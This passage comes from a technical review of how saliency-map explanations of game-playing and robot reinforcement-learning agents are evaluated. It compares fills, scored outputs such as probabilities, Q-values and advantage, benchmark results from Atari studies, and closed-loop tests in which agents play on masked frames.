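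They also used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how consistently the methods ranked from one image to the next. Alpha is 1 if the order is the same for every image and 0 if agreement is no better than chance, and researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, with the mean fill, and part of that agreement arose because the edge detector usually ranked near the bottom. Without the edge detector, alpha was 0.37 with the mean fill and 0.13 with random colors when the same number of pixels was replaced.

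A method's average score can therefore look precise even when it is a poor guide to which map is best for a particular image, and the same could happen with an average over 1,000 game states. The two fills still gave partly consistent results. For a given saliency method, individual images' scores under the two fills had rank correlations of 0.57 to 0.77. Tomsett and colleagues tested only one network and one dataset, and they present the results as proof that such tests can be unreliable, not that they always are.

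*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, the breast MRI study, provides more recent evidence. Its classifier is a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and combines information from them through a mechanism called attention. This allows the tester to remove a patch without any fill, by blocking attention to it. The study compares this attention masking with three fills, using six saliency methods and a random ranking. These are the deletion AUCs:

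| Replacement | Random ranking | Best method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.009 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.077 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.153 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.176 |

The best method's score changes little between rows, while the score for random removal changes a lot. When removed patches are filled with black, random removal destroys the prediction almost as fast as removing the highest-ranked patches, so the test barely separates a good map from a useless one. One of the six methods scored slightly worse than random.

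The "black" used in the MRI study was 10 standard deviations below the mean, far darker than anything in the test scans. Filling with the darkest value in each scan worked much better, so darkness alone was not the problem. The poor result for black may therefore not carry over to games like Breakout, where black is an ordinary pixel value.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* also emphasizes that the ranking of methods depends on the fill, but its evidence for this is weaker for the top-ranked methods. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout were the top two under every replacement. They swapped places only under black, where their scores differed by 0.001 and their confidence intervals overlapped. The study did not vary the size of the removed pieces. Size and fill probably interact, since a blur that removes a small ball would leave a large object visible.

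Attention masking would be attractive for agents built on transformers. The convolutional networks that play most Atari games have no equivalent, so testers still have to choose what replaces the removed pixels.

### How much the fill matters for game agents

Zuo and colleagues tested VisionMask in six environments: Super Mario Bros., Enduro, Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man, the first-person shooter VizDoom and the highway simulator. They compared it with LIME, RISE, SARFA, the method of Greydanus and colleagues, and Explainer, which also trains a network to draw masks but was designed for image classifiers. Each cell gives the deletion AUC followed by the insertion AUC, in percent:

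| Method | Mario | Enduro | Seaquest | Ms. Pac-Man | VizDoom | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 27.0 / 30.2 | 36.3 / 38.0 | 14.3 / 21.4 | 32.7 / 37.7 | 35.1 / 11.2 | 20.0 / 23.6 |
| RISE | 18.9 / 38.0 | 37.6 / 39.1 | 8.1 / 29.0 | 26.2 / 45.7 | 14.6 / 14.5 | 20.0 / 22.1 |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 56.4 / 20.2 | 34.6 / 33.3 | 14.4 / 7.9 | 39.1 / 14.2 | 20.7 / 17.2 | 20.9 / 24.7 |
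| SARFA | 55.6 / 21.4 | 33.3 / 33.4 | 7.6 / 8.7 | 18.8 / 15.6 | 16.7 / 17.4 | 20.4 / 25.6 |
| Explainer | 23.6 / 49.0 | 34.2 / 33.1 | 13.4 / 30.0 | 19.6 / 59.2 | 14.4 / 17.6 | 20.4 / 24.4 |
| VisionMask | 20.4 / 67.6 | 32.9 / 41.2 | 6.4 / 34.3 | 17.0 / 62.8 | 14.2 / 18.1 | 19.8 / 25.8 |

VisionMask has the best insertion score in all six environments and the best deletion score in five. Its deletion leads are small, between 0.2 and 1.8 points. Its insertion lead is 18.6 points in Super Mario Bros. but under 5 points everywhere else.

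The fill probably contributes to these leads. VisionMask trains on masked frames, and Zuo and colleagues use the same symbol, $r$, for the fill in their training formula and in their formulas for the two tests. If the fill was also the same, insertion tested VisionMask on much the same kind of frame that it was trained to produce, whereas Greydanus and colleagues, for example, make their maps by blurring.

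This mismatch might help explain some very poor scores. In Super Mario Bros., the maps of Greydanus and colleagues had a deletion AUC of 56.4% and an insertion AUC of only 20.2%. If the curves cover the whole frame and both tests use the same fill, a random ranking has the same expected AUC in both, because a random order is still random when reversed. At least one of the two scores must then be worse than chance. But the blur may not be the cause, since the maps could also have been wrong about this agent.

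Zuo and colleagues also compared four fills on Super Mario Bros. Sparseness here is a measure of how strongly a map concentrates its scores on a few pixels. All values are percentages:

| Fill | Insertion AUC | Deletion AUC | Insertion minus deletion | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background color | 67.5 | 20.4 | 47.1 | 62.3 |
| Black | 51.7 | 16.8 | 34.9 | 28.5 |
| Dataset mean | 54.5 | 18.2 | 36.3 | 45.5 |
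| Blur | 56.9 | 25.0 | 31.9 | 56.6 |

Filling the removed pixels with the background color gives the best insertion results, while black gives the best deletion results. Zuo and colleagues chose the background color because its results were more balanced across all their measures.

How to interpret these numbers depends on whether the fill changed in training, in testing, or in both. Zuo and colleagues write that they varied $r$ in the training formula, but they do not specify whether they also varied it in the tests. Sparseness depends only on the map, not on the fill used in testing, so its drop from 62.3% to 28.5% means that the maps differed and that the fill must have changed at least in training.

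If only the training fill changed, all four sets of maps were tested with the same fill, presumably the background color. In that case, the maps trained with that color had an advantage, so their high insertion score is not surprising. The deletion score of the maps trained with black would be more interesting, because they beat the others on a fill that was not used in their training.

If the test's fill changed as well, the table does not compare maps on equal terms, because an insertion curve that starts from a blurred screen can differ from one that starts from a black screen before the map has any influence. The results for black, mean and blur fit this explanation fairly well. Both AUCs rise in that order, as they would if black lowered the probability of the chosen action along both curves and blur kept it up by leaving information behind. The background color does not fit, because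 its insertion score is higher than blur's and its deletion score is lower.

On either reading, the lead of 67.5% over 51.7% is not good evidence that training with the background color makes maps more faithful. Each fill also has only one result, with no measure of how much it would vary if VisionMask were retrained. In another comparison on the same game, Zuo and colleagues varied the maximum size of the marked area. Their recommended setting had an insertion AUC of 57.0%, about 10 points below the background result. That gap is nearly as large as the one between background and blur.

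A better experiment would be to train VisionMask once with each fill, then test every version and a random ranking with all four fills. This would separate the effect of the maps from the effect of the test. It should also be quick. Zuo and colleagues report that ten passes through the training data took about 0.7 hours, so training four versions for that long would take less than three hours, plus the time to compute the curves.

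## Which output of the agent is scored

For an image classifier, testers usually record the probability of the predicted class. For an agent, they can record the probability, logit or Q-value of the chosen action, that action's advantage over the others, or the state value. They can also measure how much the action probabilities have changed overall, or check whether the agent still chooses the same action. These outputs measure different things, and switching from one to another can reverse the ranking of the same saliency maps.

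### The three-patch example with a different output

In the example with a ball, a score display and a paddle, map A ranked the ball first and map B ranked the score display first. Map A did better when the tester recorded the probability of moving right. Suppose the tester records $Q(\text{right})$ instead, divided by its starting value of 6 so that both deletion curves start at 1:

| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | AUC |
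|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Map B | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.39 |

Map B now has the better (lower) deletion AUC and the better (higher) insertion AUC, 0.61 to 0.56 on insertion. A random ranking averages 0.50 on both tests. The ball adds 2 to $Q(\text{right})$ only, but the score display adds 3 to both Q-values, so removing the score display halves the reward the agent expects without changing which way it moves. Map B therefore explains the agent's expected reward well but explains poorly why it moved right.

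Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, show a similar split in a real agent playing Ms. Pac-Man. They blurred one small region of the frame at a time and recorded the change in both the action probabilities and the state value. The action-probability map mostly marked the area around Pac-Man, while the state-value map mostly marked the score display. For a second agent, which had a built-in attention mechanism, the state-value map instead followed paths through the maze. Each map covers a single frame, so the maps don't show how common the split is.

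Greydanus and colleagues also found that the actor and the critic of the same network generally depend on very different regions of the frame. In Breakout, their critic map marked the corner of the wall where the agent was digging a tunnel, and their actor map marked the ball and the paddle.

### Probabilities and logits

The probability of the chosen action is the closest equivalent to the class probability scored in the classifier test. It measures how strongly the visible pixels favor that action over the others. It stays between 0 and 1 in every state, so a few extreme states cannot dominate the average.

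Its weakness is saturation: when the agent is nearly certain, the probability hardly responds to lost evidence. With two actions, the softmax depends only on the gap $g$ between their logits:

$$\pi(a^* \mid s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g}}$$

If hiding an object reduces the gap from 10 to 5, the object accounted for half of the agent's preference, but the probability only falls from 0.99995 to 0.993. If the gap starts at 1, the same drop of 5 takes the probability from 0.73 to 0.02. A deletion curve that plots probability can therefore stay flat while the deletion procedure removes one important object after another.

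The logit of the chosen action does not saturate, but it can change when the policy does not. Adding the same number $c$ to every logit cancels out in the softmax:

$$\frac{e^{z_a + c}}{\sum_b e^{z_b + c}} = \frac{e^{c}\, e^{z_a}}{e^{c} \sum_b e^{z_b}} = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

If hiding an object lowers all the logits by 3, a curve based on one logit falls by 3 even though the agent behaves as before. In an actor-critic agent, the overall level of the logits has no clear meaning, because the policy's training objective depends on the logits only through the action probabilities.

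A tester can avoid both problems by recording the log-odds of the chosen action:

$$\log \frac{\pi(a^* \mid s)}{1 - \pi(a^* \mid s)} = z_{a^*} - \log \sum_{b \neq a^*} e^{z_b}$$

A common shift also cancels in the log-odds. With two actions, the log-odds equal the gap $g$, so they fall from 10 to 5 in the first example. But log-odds have no upper limit, so an average gives more weight to states in which the agent is extremely certain.

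A DQN raises a further problem because it has no policy output. Testers can turn its Q-values into "probabilities" with a softmax, but the result depends on the scale of the rewards. In the Pong position with Q-values of 2.0, 1.9 and 1.2 for up, stay and down, the softmax gives "up" a probability of 0.42. If every reward in the game were ten times as large, the Q-values would be 20, 19 and 12, and the softmax would give 0.73, although the agent would still move up. With rewards a hundred times as large, it would give more than 0.999. Dividing the Q-values by a constant before applying the softmax can correct for this, but the agent does not determine which constant to use.

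The reward scale may explain why the curves of Zuo and colleagues were so close to indifference in the highway simulator. Their highway agent is a DQN, so its action probabilities presumably come from a softmax over Q-values. They trained it with a discount factor of 0.8, which limits the return to five times the largest single-step reward. If the Q-values are small, the gaps between them are small too, and the softmax is nearly uniform even when the agent consistently prefers one action.

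Another measure from Zuo and colleagues fits this explanation. They checked how often the agent chose its original action when it saw a frame masked according to the map. In the highway simulator, this happened in 77.8% of states for LIME and 98.1% for VisionMask, although the two methods had almost the same deletion AUC. The agent's choices depended on what the masks left visible, but the softmax hid most of the difference in the AUCs.

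### Q-value, state value and advantage

The Q-value of the chosen action is the sum of the state value and the action's advantage, so a curve based on it mixes how good the situation looks with why this action is better than the others. The state value will often dominate, since a single joystick move rarely changes the expected reward by much. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, make a related distinction between explaining an agent's behavior, its outcomes and its predictions.

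For an actor-critic agent, the tester can record the state value directly from the critic. This helps explain why the predicted return is high or low. But the critic only helps to train the actor, and the agent can play without it afterward, so a map can be entirely faithful to the critic and still show nothing about why the agent acts as it does.

The advantage is a better choice for explaining actions because a change that affects all Q-values equally cancels out. The standard definition does not work for a DQN, however. Because a DQN simply picks the largest Q-value, that Q-value is also the state value, and the chosen action's advantage is zero in every intact frame. Huber and colleagues avoid this by comparing the chosen action with the plain average over all actions:

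$$A(s,a^*) = Q(s,a^*) - \frac{1}{n} \sum_{a} Q(s,a)$$

where $n$ is the number of actions. In the three-patch example, this advantage is 1 with the ball and 0 without it. Map A has a deletion AUC of 0.17 and map B has 0.50, so map A is ahead again.

But the plain average gives bad actions as much weight as good ones. In the Pong position, the average Q-value is 1.7 and the advantage of "up" is 0.3. Suppose hiding an object raises the Q-value of "down" from 1.2 to 1.8 and changes nothing else. The average rises to 1.9 and the advantage of "up" falls by two thirds, to 0.1, even though its lead over the next-best action, "stay", is unchanged. Recording the lead over the best other action would avoid this. However, both the lead and the advantage are in units of reward, like a Q-value, so states where a lot of reward is at stake dominate an average over states.

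### Two formulas for making a map

Saliency methods that perturb the frame have to make the same choice of output. If a prime marks the outputs after blurring the region around location $(i,j)$, the actor and critic maps of Greydanus and colleagues are

$$S_\pi(i,j) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_a (z_a - z'_a)^2, \qquad S_V(i,j) = \frac{1}{2} (V - V')^2$$

They chose logits for the actor map because logits gave sharper maps than softmax probabilities. A likely reason is that a confident agent's probabilities are saturated, so they hardly move when only a small region changes. Mott and colleagues used the probabilities in the same formula, so maps attributed to the same method can measure different outputs.

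The actor formula counts common shifts of the logits as well as changes in the agent's preferences. If $\Delta_a = z_a - z'_a$ is the change in each logit and $\bar\Delta$ is the average change over the $n$ actions, then

$$\sum_a \Delta_a^2 = n\,\bar\Delta^2 + \sum_a (\Delta_a - \bar\Delta)^2$$

The first term on the right is the common shift, which has no effect on the policy. For a DQN, Huber and colleagues use the Q-values in place of logits, so this term mostly measures changes in how good the situation looks.

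Puri and colleagues designed SARFA to exclude such changes. They apply a softmax to the Q-values and measure how much probability the chosen action $\hat a$ loses when they perturb a feature, turning the state $s$ into $s'$:

$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$$

They then apply a second softmax to the remaining actions only, $P_{\text{rem}}$, and measure how much the perturbation has changed it with the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The final score combines the two parts:

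$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{rem}}(s') \,\|\, P_{\text{rem}}(s)\big)}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

$K$ is 1 if the relative standing of the other actions stays the same and approaches 0 if it changes a lot. The score $S$ is the harmonic mean of $K$ and $\Delta p$, so it is high only if both are high.

The two formulas produce the two maps in the three-patch example. Suppose the tester covers one patch at a time with the fill and uses the Q-values as logits. The formula of Greydanus and colleagues gives $\frac{1}{2}(3^2 + 3^2) = 9$ for the score display, $\frac{1}{2}(2^2 + 0^2) = 2$ for the ball and $\frac{1}{2}(1^2 + 1^2) = 1$ for the paddle, so it ranks the patches as in map B. For SARFA, $\Delta p$ is 0.38 for the ball and 0 for the other two patches. There is only one other action, so $K$ is 1. SARFA therefore gives 0.55 for the ball and 0 for the others,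 which puts the ball first, as in map A.

SARFA's second part is more debatable. In the chess position where the program played a bishop to b6, removing a black pawn made a different bishop move more attractive but did not change the Q-value of the chosen move. Puri and colleagues consider the pawn irrelevant, and $K$ lowers its score. But the pawn is part of the reason the program preferred one bishop move to the other. A deletion curve based on the chosen move's probability or advantage would give a better score to a map that ranks the pawn highly, because removing the pawn lowers both. SARFA and these curves therefore measure slightly different things, though they all concern the choice of action.

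SARFA also depends on the scale of the Q-values. For example, it would give different maps of the same move if a chess program's evaluations were in hundredths of a pawn instead of pawns.

Another weakness of measuring the change over all actions is that it ignores direction. Suppose an agent gives three actions probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. One perturbation might change these to 0.84, 0.14 and 0.02, another to 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02, and a third to 0.90, 0.02 and 0.08. All three move 6 percentage points of probability from one action to another. But the first removed evidence for the chosen action, the second removed evidence against it, and the third only shifted probability between two actions that the agent was unlikely to take. Distances between distributions are useful for finding everything that affects the policy, but not for explaining one action.

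Huber and colleagues found evidence of this problem using sanity checks. They replaced a DQN's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backward, and compared the new maps with the original. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change a lot. The maps of Greydanus and colleagues changed little when only the output layer was random, although this layer determines which action has the highest Q-value. Using black circles instead of blur made little difference, but scoring only the chosen action's Q-value instead of all of them made the maps far more sensitive to the output layer. Scoring all the Q-values may make the maps less sensitive because a large change in the preceding layer still causes a large total change in the Q-values when the output weights are random.

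### Whether the agent still chooses the same action

The simplest output is whether the agent still picks its original action. It works for any agent with discrete actions, and it is unaffected by the reward scale or by a constant added to every action's score. It also measures what an observer would notice. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) bases its explanations on this criterion, for games whose states consist of a few discrete variables. It searches for the connected region of states around the current one in which the action stays the same, and for the smallest changes to the state that change the action.

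The drawback is that each step shows only whether the agent still chooses its original action in a given state. An agent that strongly prefers one action may keep choosing it until most of the evidence is gone, while an agent with two nearly equal options may switch after a trivial change. In the three-patch example, the two actions tie once the ball is gone. If the program breaks ties in favor of "right", the action never changes and both maps have flat deletion curves.

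In *Visual Explanation of Deep Q-Network for Robot Navigation by Fine-tuning Attention Branch*, Maruyama, Fukui and colleagues (2022) used this output for a household robot. A DQN chose whether to move forward, turn left or turn right. Its input was an image with each pixel labeled as furniture, wall or floor, plus the direction and distance of the next waypoint. After training the DQN, they froze it and added a small network, the attention branch, which learned to predict the DQN's action and produced a saliency map in the process.

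To test the maps, they treated the DQN's original action as the correct label and plotted accuracy as they removed or restored the marked regions. On both deletion and insertion, their maps did better than a random ranking and VisualBackProp, an older method that combines the network's internal feature maps. The random ranking makes this test more informative than comparing saliency methods alone, but they report only curves, without AUCs.

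This result calls for caution for two reasons. First, Maruyama and colleagues describe the test as scoring the attention branch, but it is not clear whether the masked images went to the DQN or to the branch. If they went to the branch, the curves show how well the maps explain a network that imitates the agent. Second, a robot with a waypoint on its right may turn right even if it sees no image, so accuracy on an empty image could be well above the one in three expected from guessing. The curves for random removal are therefore a better reference point than zero.

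Zuo and colleagues measured agreement in a single step instead of along a curve. They blended each frame with the fill according to the map's scores, so a pixel with a score of 0.3 kept 30% of its original value. The result therefore depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. RISE's maps were almost uniform, yet the agent kept its original action in 80.5% to 92.6% of states, depending on the environment. A uniform map fades the whole frame evenly and leaves every object visible, so the agent can still play from it even though the map highlights nothing in particular.

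In Ms. Pac-Man, RISE had an agreement rate of 92.6% and SARFA 42.4%, but SARFA had the better deletion AUC. The two metrics disagree partly because of the blending, since the deletion curve does not use the size of the scores.

### The Atari benchmark

The best evidence on how much the choice of output matters for real agents is the Atari benchmark of Huber and colleagues, whose final version appeared in 2022. They trained one DQN on each of four games. The Breakout and Space Invaders agents played very well, while the Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite agents played badly. The benchmark compares occlusion, SARFA, RISE, LIME and the method of Greydanus and colleagues. It tests LIME with three ways of dividing the frame into superpixels and uses a random ranking as the control.

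The insertion curves for each game cover 1,000 states, with a black fill and with uniform noise. They measure the Q-value of the chosen action and its advantage over the average action. The Q-value was meant to test how well a map explains the state value, and the advantage to test how well the map explains the choice of action.

They first tried 4,918 combinations of settings for the saliency methods on ten varied states. Among settings that took at most about three seconds per map, they chose those with the best combined performance across both fills and both outputs, to avoid favoring one version of the test. The settings chosen for occlusion and SARFA both cover very small regions with black.

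#### Normalizing the curves

The Q-values varied widely between states, from around 1 to around 50 in Ms. Pac-Man, so some states could have dominated the average. Huber and colleagues considered two ways to correct for this. If $x$ is the output at some step, $t$ the output for the intact frame and $b$ the output for the fully masked frame, the two corrected values are

$$\frac{x}{t} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{x - b}{t - b}$$

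The second option makes every insertion curve start at 0 and end at 1. But the agents sometimes gave the fully masked frame a higher value than the intact one, which makes the denominator negative and turns the curve upside down.

Suppose the Q-value is 2 for the intact frame and 3 for the fully masked one. If restoring the most important object raises the Q-value from 3 to 4, the normalized value falls from 0 to −1, so the map gets a lower score for correctly identifying the object. If the Q-values for the intact and fully masked frames are almost equal, even a tiny change in the output causes a very large change in the normalized value.

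To choose between the options, they computed the standard deviation of the AUC over the 1,000 Ms. Pac-Man states and both fills, for 28 versions of occlusion:

| Normalization | Q-value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.16 to 10.17 | 0.84 to 1.42 |
| Divide by intact output | 1.14 to 2.06 | 1.99 to 3.78 |
| Scale from 0 to 1 | 10.33 to 48.56 | 9.45 to 165.20 |

They chose the option with the smallest spread for each output, so they divided Q-values by the intact value and left advantages as they were. The results are a good reason to reject scaling from 0 to 1, which produces far more spread than dividing by the intact output. The results are less useful for deciding whether to normalize at all, because dividing every score by 10 would also reduce the spread tenfold without making the test more reliable.

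Scaling between the two ends of the curve is still used elsewhere. *Saliency-R1* scales the log-likelihood of a vision-language model's answers between its values for the blank and original images. This is safe only if the blank image reliably gives a much lower log-likelihood than the original.

#### Results with a black fill

These are the average insertion AUCs when black replaces the missing pixels. Higher is better. The LIME column shows the best of LIME's three versions. The columns for gray occlusion and SARFA with blur come from a follow-up experiment.

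| Game and output | Occlusion, black | Occlusion, gray | SARFA, black | SARFA, blur | Greydanus and colleagues | RISE | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, Q-value | 3.08 | 0.32 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 1.01 | 2.83 | 0.53 |
| Breakout, Q-value | 3.16 | 1.99 | 1.97 | 3.00 | 3.04 | 3.39 | 7.48 | 2.13 |
| Frostbite, Q-value | 5.65 | 0.50 | 1.53 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 2.40 | 5.12 | 0.51 |
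| Space Invaders, Q-value | 1.01 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, advantage | 1.23 | −0.13 | 1.70 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Breakout, advantage | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Frostbite, advantage | 0.59 | 0.16 | 1.22 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Space Invaders, advantage | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

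The reversal from the three-patch example appears in all four games. With black as the covering color for both methods, occlusion scores higher than SARFA on the Q-value but lower on the advantage. In Ms. Pac-Man, occlusion scores 3.08 to SARFA's 0.83 on the Q-value, and 1.23 to SARFA's 1.70 on the advantage. Both comparisons use the same maps, states and covering color, so the reversal must come from the choice of which output to score.

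One would expect this from the formulas. Occlusion scores a pixel by how far the Q-value falls, while SARFA's softmax cancels any change that all the Q-values share. Huber and colleagues also noticed that none of the SARFA maps they looked at for Ms. Pac-Man marked the score display, whereas the other methods' maps often did. The score is a good indicator of the state value, but a player doesn't need it to choose the next move.

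However, the Q-value test rewards maps for pushing the Q-value far above its true level. Scores are divided by the Q-value on the intact frame, so a map that restored this value in the first step and kept it there would have an AUC of about 1. Occlusion's AUC of 3.08 in Ms. Pac-Man means that the agent's Q-value on partly masked frames averaged about three times its value on the real frame. In Breakout, even a random ranking averaged 2.13.

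Some overshoot is legitimate. In the weighted-sum model, the best insertion order restores everything that counts in favor of the action before anything that counts against it, so the output rises above its final value along the way. But the AUC does not separate this overshoot from overshoot that occurs because the agent misjudges a strange frame. Measuring how far each point on the curve is from the intact output, in either direction, would at least stop a map from raising its score by overshooting.

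#### Results with a noise fill

These are the results for the same maps when uniform noise replaces the missing pixels:

| Game and output | Occlusion, black | Occlusion, gray | SARFA, black | SARFA, blur | Greydanus and colleagues | RISE | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, Q-value | 0.54 | 2.98 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Breakout, Q-value | −0.72 | −0.83 | −3.19 | −0.80 | −1.01 | −0.97 | −0.48 | −2.21 |
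| Frostbite, Q-value | 0.56 | 3.54 | 0.73 | 1.13 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Space Invaders, Q-value | −0.70 | 0.07 | −0.80 | −0.75 | −0.60 | −0.39 | −0.81 | −1.10 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, advantage | −0.52 | 0.44 | −0.74 | 1.12 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.36 | −0.22 |
| Breakout, advantage | −0.42 | 0.40 | −0.92 | −0.40 | −1.52 | 0.85 | −0.05 | −0.76 |
| Frostbite, advantage | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
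| Space Invaders, advantage | 0.76 | 1.04 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

Many of the earlier leads disappear. When the advantage is scored, the random ranking beat every method in the original comparison on both Frostbite and Space Invaders. The margins are tiny, though. In Frostbite, the random ranking averaged 0.40 and the runner-up 0.38, and both scores had a standard deviation of 1.2 across states. Even if all 1,000 states were independent, each average would have a standard error of about 0.04. It is safer to conclude that none of the original maps clearly beat chance on these two tests.

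Huber and colleagues suspected that the color used to make the maps was responsible, so they repeated the test using gray for occlusion and blur for SARFA. In Ms. Pac-Man, this reversed occlusion's results for the Q-value. Its AUC with the noise fill rose from 0.54 to 2.98, moving it from below the random ranking to first place, while its AUC with the black fill fell from 3.08 to 0.32, moving it from first place to below the random ranking. The pattern in Frostbite was nearly the same, but in Breakout the change of color hardly affected occlusion's score for the Q-value with the noise fill.

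The weighted-sum model predicts this reversal, because noise has the same average effect as gray, and an occlusion map does best when the test uses the same fill that was used to make the map. Black occlusion also gives a score of zero to pixels that are already black, but these pixels matter with a noise fill, since restoring them removes bright specks from the background.

SARFA showed the same reversal for the advantage in Ms. Pac-Man. Switching its occlusion from black to blur raised its AUC from −0.74 to 1.12 with the noise fill and lowered it from 1.70 to 0.23 with the black fill. Huber and colleagues found this surprising, because researchers had adopted blur to avoid depending on a particular color. A possible explanation is that blur, like gray, brightens dark pixels near an object and so gives them a score, while black leaves them unchanged.

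Breakout does not fit most of these patterns. LIME often did best there, and the scores varied more between states than in any other game. RISE came closest to working in every version of the test, but it usually did much worse than occlusion or SARFA when those methods used the same color and scored output as the test.

Huber and colleagues conclude that researchers should first decide what they want to know and then choose a method to match. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, SARFA with black covering is suited to finding which visible objects mattered for the agent's move, and black occlusion to finding which mattered for the state value. This advice is sensible, but if each method scores best when the test uses its own color and output, that result is weak evidence that its maps are more faithful in general. The effect of the output on the ranking is still convincing, at least with the black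 fill, because it has the same direction in four games. The benchmark covers only one trained agent per game and includes no deletion curves.

### Later comparisons

No later benchmark appears to have repeated this comparison of outputs. The closest is Zuo and colleagues' evaluation of VisionMask, which covers more environments and includes PPO agents as well as DQNs. But it scores only the chosen action's probability and whether the action stays the same, so it cannot separate features that matter to the state value from those that matter to the choice of action. In 2025, Beylier and colleagues still described a lack of systematic, quantitative work on saliency maps for agents.

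*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) introduces a benchmark based on Crafter, an open-world survival game. The benchmark gives a language model a written explanation of an agent and scores the explanation by how well the language model predicts the agent's action in a new state. This resembles the same-action criterion, but it tests text and does not mask any pixels.

In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) argue that researchers still have no way to check a saliency map against an agent's true mechanism. They rebuilt the Atari console as a differentiable program whose memory and screen exactly match the original emulator's on 64 games. Researchers can use it to test gradient-based explanations on a complex system whose workings are fully known. However, that system is the console, so it does not provide a correct saliency map for a neural network that plays on it.

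All the outputs compared here come from the agent's response to a single situation. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes another way to measure faithfulness, in which researchers remove the features marked as important and see how much the agent's performance drops.

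## Playing the game on masked frames

The curves described so far use recorded frames, so the agent never acts on a masked frame and a wrong choice has no consequences. In a closed-loop test, the agent plays the game seeing only masked frames, and the tester records its return.

### How the closed-loop test works

Helmboldt (2022), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis, ran the test on Atari Breakout. At each time step, the program does the following:

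1. It feeds the true frame stack to the agent and computes a saliency map for the action the agent would choose.
2. It replaces a fixed percentage of the pixels, those ranked highest by the map, with the fill.
3. It feeds the masked stack to the same agent and sends the action the agent now chooses to the game.
4. It collects the reward and the next true frame, then starts again.

The tester runs at least one episode for each percentage of pixels removed and plots the return against that percentage. As with a deletion curve, an early collapse in the return indicates a faithful map. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* also describes the reverse test, which removes the unimportant pixels and should leave the return almost unchanged.

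Return gives weight to the decisions that affect the score. While the ball in Pong is flying toward the opponent, the agent can move its paddle almost at random without losing a point. A deletion curve counts a changed action in such a frame as much as one made just before the ball arrives, but only the second affects the return. Beechey and colleagues argue that earlier explanations based on Shapley values (the idea from game theory behind SHAP) did not explain outcomes, although outcomes are the main thing that distinguishes an agent from a classifier.

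The disadvantage of playing on masked frames is that errors compound. If a Breakout agent hits each ball with probability $q$, it averages $q/(1-q)$ hits before losing a life, which is 99 when $q$ is 0.99 and 19 when $q$ is 0.95. Masking that causes four extra misses per hundred balls therefore cuts the number of hits by about 80%. The agent's return can fall sharply even when its decisions change only slightly.

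Early mistakes also take the agent to situations it would not otherwise visit, where it may play badly even with a clear view. Masking a single frame and then letting the agent play on normally can limit this. *BXRL* (2026) describes local and global versions of a Shapley method that scores features by expected return. The local version hides features in one state only, and the global version hides them in every state. The local version avoids the buildup of errors, but one masked decision usually changes the return very little, so measuring the effect takes many episodes.

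Closed-loop tests are also noisy. In the Breakout example, if misses are independent, the number of returns over five lives has a standard deviation of about 45% of its average. Real agents' scores vary a lot even without masking. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) measured a DQN's Breakout score over 30 unmasked episodes and got a 95% confidence interval of 85 to 178.

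More episodes take a lot of computation because each one needs new maps. With recorded frames, one map per state is enough for the whole curve, but in a closed-loop test each percentage leads the agent to different states. Helmboldt's version of RISE runs the network on 8,000 masked inputs per map. A single curve with 100 percentages and one 1,000-step episode per percentage would therefore require 800 million inputs.

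### Evidence from robots

In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) ranked a robot policy's inputs by immediate effect and by effect on the final outcome, then compared the rankings. The policy receives images from two cameras, its arm position and a written instruction. They divided each of 30 simulated tasks into three to six phases and ranked blocks, each being one type of input during one phase. To hide a block, they replaced it with an average image, an average arm position or an empty instruction, then reran the task from the same start with fresh observations at every step.

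Kim and Park tested two rankings of blocks. The action-based ranking ordered blocks by how much hiding each one changed the robot's next action. The outcome-based ranking ordered them by their effect on final success, averaged over many combinations of hidden blocks. Kim and Park hid the top one to five blocks in each ranking and measured the loss in success, so a higher score is better, unlike with the usual deletion AUC. The outcome-based ranking scored 0.810, the action-based ranking 0.670 and a random ranking 0.278.

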